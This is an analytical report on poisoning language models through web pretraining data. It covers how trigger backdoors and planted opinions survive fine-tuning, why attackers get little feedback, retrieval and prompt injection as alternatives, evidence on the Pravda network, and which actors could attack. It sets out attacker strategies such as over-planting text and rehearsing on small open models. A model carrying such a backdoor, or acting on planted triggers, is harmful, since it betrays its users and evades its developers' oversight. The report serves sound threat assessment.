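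These figures are for poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, the more successful of two kinds. When the documents showed example conversations instead, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the file path was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning easily overwrites a learned way of responding but does not correct something the model has learned as a fact.

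Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning faded much more in their experiments on opinions. At a poison rate of 0.1%, fine-tuning left about 40% of the shift towards the favoured company in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, no measurable shift remained in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

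This conflicts with the earlier finding that beliefs survive post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison does not explain the difference. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 million poisoned tokens about a single pair of rivals, whereas Zhang, Rando and colleagues apparently spread 100 million over 100 comparisons. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, which may matter more.

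Backdoors with a trigger seem to survive fine-tuning better than general shifts in opinion. This may be because clean fine-tuning examples almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. As model size increased in the two recent studies, the agent backdoor grew stronger, while the shift in opinion became less likely to survive fine-tuning.

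All of these tests used far less post-training than a frontier model receives. Hu and colleagues used about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. In a single run with 50,000 poisoned documents, reinforcement learning cut the attack's success rate on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 29.4% to 20.8%. Much longer reinforcement learning might reduce it further. They also left out midtraining, a stage many developers now add after the main pretraining to train the model further on selected high-quality text.

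Midtraining could weaken a backdoor considerably. The clean training that weakened the German-switching backdoors lasted at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 28 times as many. However, a midtraining mixture can itself contain poisoned web text, and no experiment has measured how a stage this long affects a backdoor.

Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, and did so more often in larger models. But they inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, a more direct method than planting web pages. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence on whether backdoors survive safety training inconclusive.

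### The attacker gets little feedback

An attacker who posts text online doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, how it will filter them or how it will train the model. Graf and colleagues describe the attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic". The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, looked for state propaganda in Common Crawl. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) similarly concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly, "often by chance".

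Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their websites load articles with scripts that Common Crawl does not run, so it saved empty pages. DFRLab found no article text in any of the archived copies it checked.

Getting into the archive can also take a long time. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites, unrelated to the Russian newspaper. Its English-language site has been adding articles since 2023, but Common Crawl had saved only 37 of them by November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The attacker then can't see any result until a developer trains a model on those crawls and releases it.

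Even an attacker who knew the whole training recipe could not predict the outcome with confidence. Hu and colleagues trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe but different random seeds. When the trigger was the file path, the attack's final success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

The attacker can reduce this uncertainty by planting several times as much text as the experiments suggest, which is affordable if the required number of documents stays flat. The attacker can also rehearse on a small model, since several open projects publish their corpora and filtering tools. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model in the agent experiment took 16 processors 4.5 days, or 1,728 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,200 at an assumed $3 an hour. But the attacker would learn little from a rehearsal about a much larger model with unknown post-training.

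An attacker can also try the trigger on each new chatbot after its release. This costs almost nothing, but it gives feedback only once per model. If the test fails, the attacker can't tell whether the crawler missed the pages, a filter removed them or post-training erased the effect.

### Cheaper ways to influence a chatbot

Many chatbots search the web before answering and use the pages they find, a process called retrieval. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim can publish a page that the search is likely to return. They don't have to wait for a new model, and they can check the result by asking the chatbot and looking at its sources.

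Retrieval is a better target than pretraining for many commercial and political campaigns, especially since opinions planted in pretraining tend to fade. But attacks on retrieval are easier to remedy. DFRLab points out that a company can block an offending website from its chatbot's searches but cannot remove a page from a finished model in the same way.

To use a backdoor with a rare trigger, an attacker must get the trigger into something the model reads, such as a web page that an agent visits. The attacker could instead put a malicious instruction on that page, an attack known as prompt injection, without poisoning the model. The backdoor is worth the trouble only if the model resists such instructions but still reacts to the trigger.

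Pretraining poison still has some advantages over these alternatives. It works when a model has no web access, and it remains in copies that users have downloaded. An ordinary trigger can also appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to be involved when the backdoor fires.

### Has it happened already?

No public report appears to have confirmed that anyone has planted a backdoor in a deployed frontier model through the open web. The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt at a related kind of poisoning, which aims to spread claims rather than install a trigger. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

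The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers described influencing chatbots as the network's "potential intent", while DFRLab calls this aim almost certain.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. This finding does not show that the claims had entered the chatbots' training data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", in a passage quoted by Meduza (2025), an independent Russian news outlet.

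A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found the problem to be much rarer. It put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim, and many of the others warned that the claims were unverified. The study criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

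They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects with little reliable coverage. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, the models would have cited it in answers to many kinds of question.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker would probably succeed first on subjects with little competing text. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both contribute, and the researchers acknowledge that people may create data voids on purpose. Their test gives good reason to doubt that chatbots often repeat Pravda's claims, but it provides little evidence about training, since all four chatbots could search the web.

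DFRLab tested for training effects more directly. It gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not gone through post-training. If the model continued with the article's own words, the text was probably in its training data.

| Material | What the investigators found | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, in chatbot answers | Citations of its websites | Retrieval |
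| Pravda network, English-language site | About 40,000 pages in Common Crawl by November 2025 | Presence in the archive, with no training effect tested |
| Article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | Llama reproduced it almost word for word | Training |
| Press release from a Chinese state broadcaster | Llama reproduced it almost word for word | Training |
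| Site from the Russian Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 archived pages, but Llama reproduced none of the text tested | No training effect found |

The RT article is good evidence that propaganda can reach a large model's training data and leave a trace. It is not evidence of a backdoor, and DFRLab does not show that RT wrote the article to influence language models. DFRLab also does not show that Meta's finished assistant would repeat the claim to users, because the test used a model without post-training.

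The failure to reproduce the Doppelgänger material is also hard to interpret. Models tend to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and Common Crawl had saved the RT article at least 17 times in 2023. A page that appeared only once could have been in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it.

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not use this model to test their effect. DFRLab still predicts that the archived pages will almost certainly skew future models, but its evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the pages are available to developers who train on Common Crawl and don't filter them out.

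### How much does the lack of a confirmed case show?

The absence of a confirmed backdoor is informative only if someone would probably have found one. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a probability *π* that some deployed model has such a backdoor, and a probability *q* that the public would know about it by now if it existed. After hearing of no case, the probability should fall to

*π*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *πq*).

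If *π* is 10% and *q* is 80%, the result is about 2%. If *q* is only 5%, it is still about 9.5%.

A backdoor with a secret trigger would probably go undetected, because neither ordinary use nor standard tests would reveal it and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most frontier models. An attack that changed answers to common questions would be easier to notice, so the lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence against successful attacks of that kind.

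Zhang, Rando and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large pretraining runs at several poison rates, then test which ones survive to the end. The developer would know every trigger, so it could also measure how many of the backdoors its detection tools find. This would test survival at full scale, but not how easily an outsider could get text into the corpus.

### Who could carry out an attack?

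A hobbyist can write the documents but has little control over whether crawlers collect them. Common Crawl collected 14 of Poison Fountain's pages in six months. At that rate, collecting 250 documents would take about nine years. Posting comments on other people's sites might be quicker, if moderators left enough of them up.

A commercial manipulator has more money and a clearer reason to act, but usually wants quick, visible results and so would probably target retrieval first. Some promotional text reaches models without special effort. DFRLab found that Llama could reproduce the phone number and web address of a public relations firm linked to Glassbridge, apparently from announcements in Common Crawl.

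A state can run many websites for years, test the attack on its own models and try again when a new model appears. The Pravda network shows that a large, long-running campaign is possible, but its known activity is publishing propaganda in bulk, and none of the investigators has reported a trigger in its content.

A state might also find a hidden backdoor more useful than another source of propaganda. With the agent backdoor, for instance, the attacker could change the downloaded program long after the model's release. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do and asking a person to approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues consider such controls more practical than trying to guarantee clean training data.

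An employee who can change the training data has the guaranteed access that Anthropic's objection describes, without going through the open web. Souly and colleagues also note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Poison added during fine-tuning would not have to survive all of post-training, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments showed that a simple backdoor can take fewer than 100 examples. But fine-tuning sets are much smaller than web corpora, so companies can check them more closely and may be able to trace a suspicious example to the person who supplied it.
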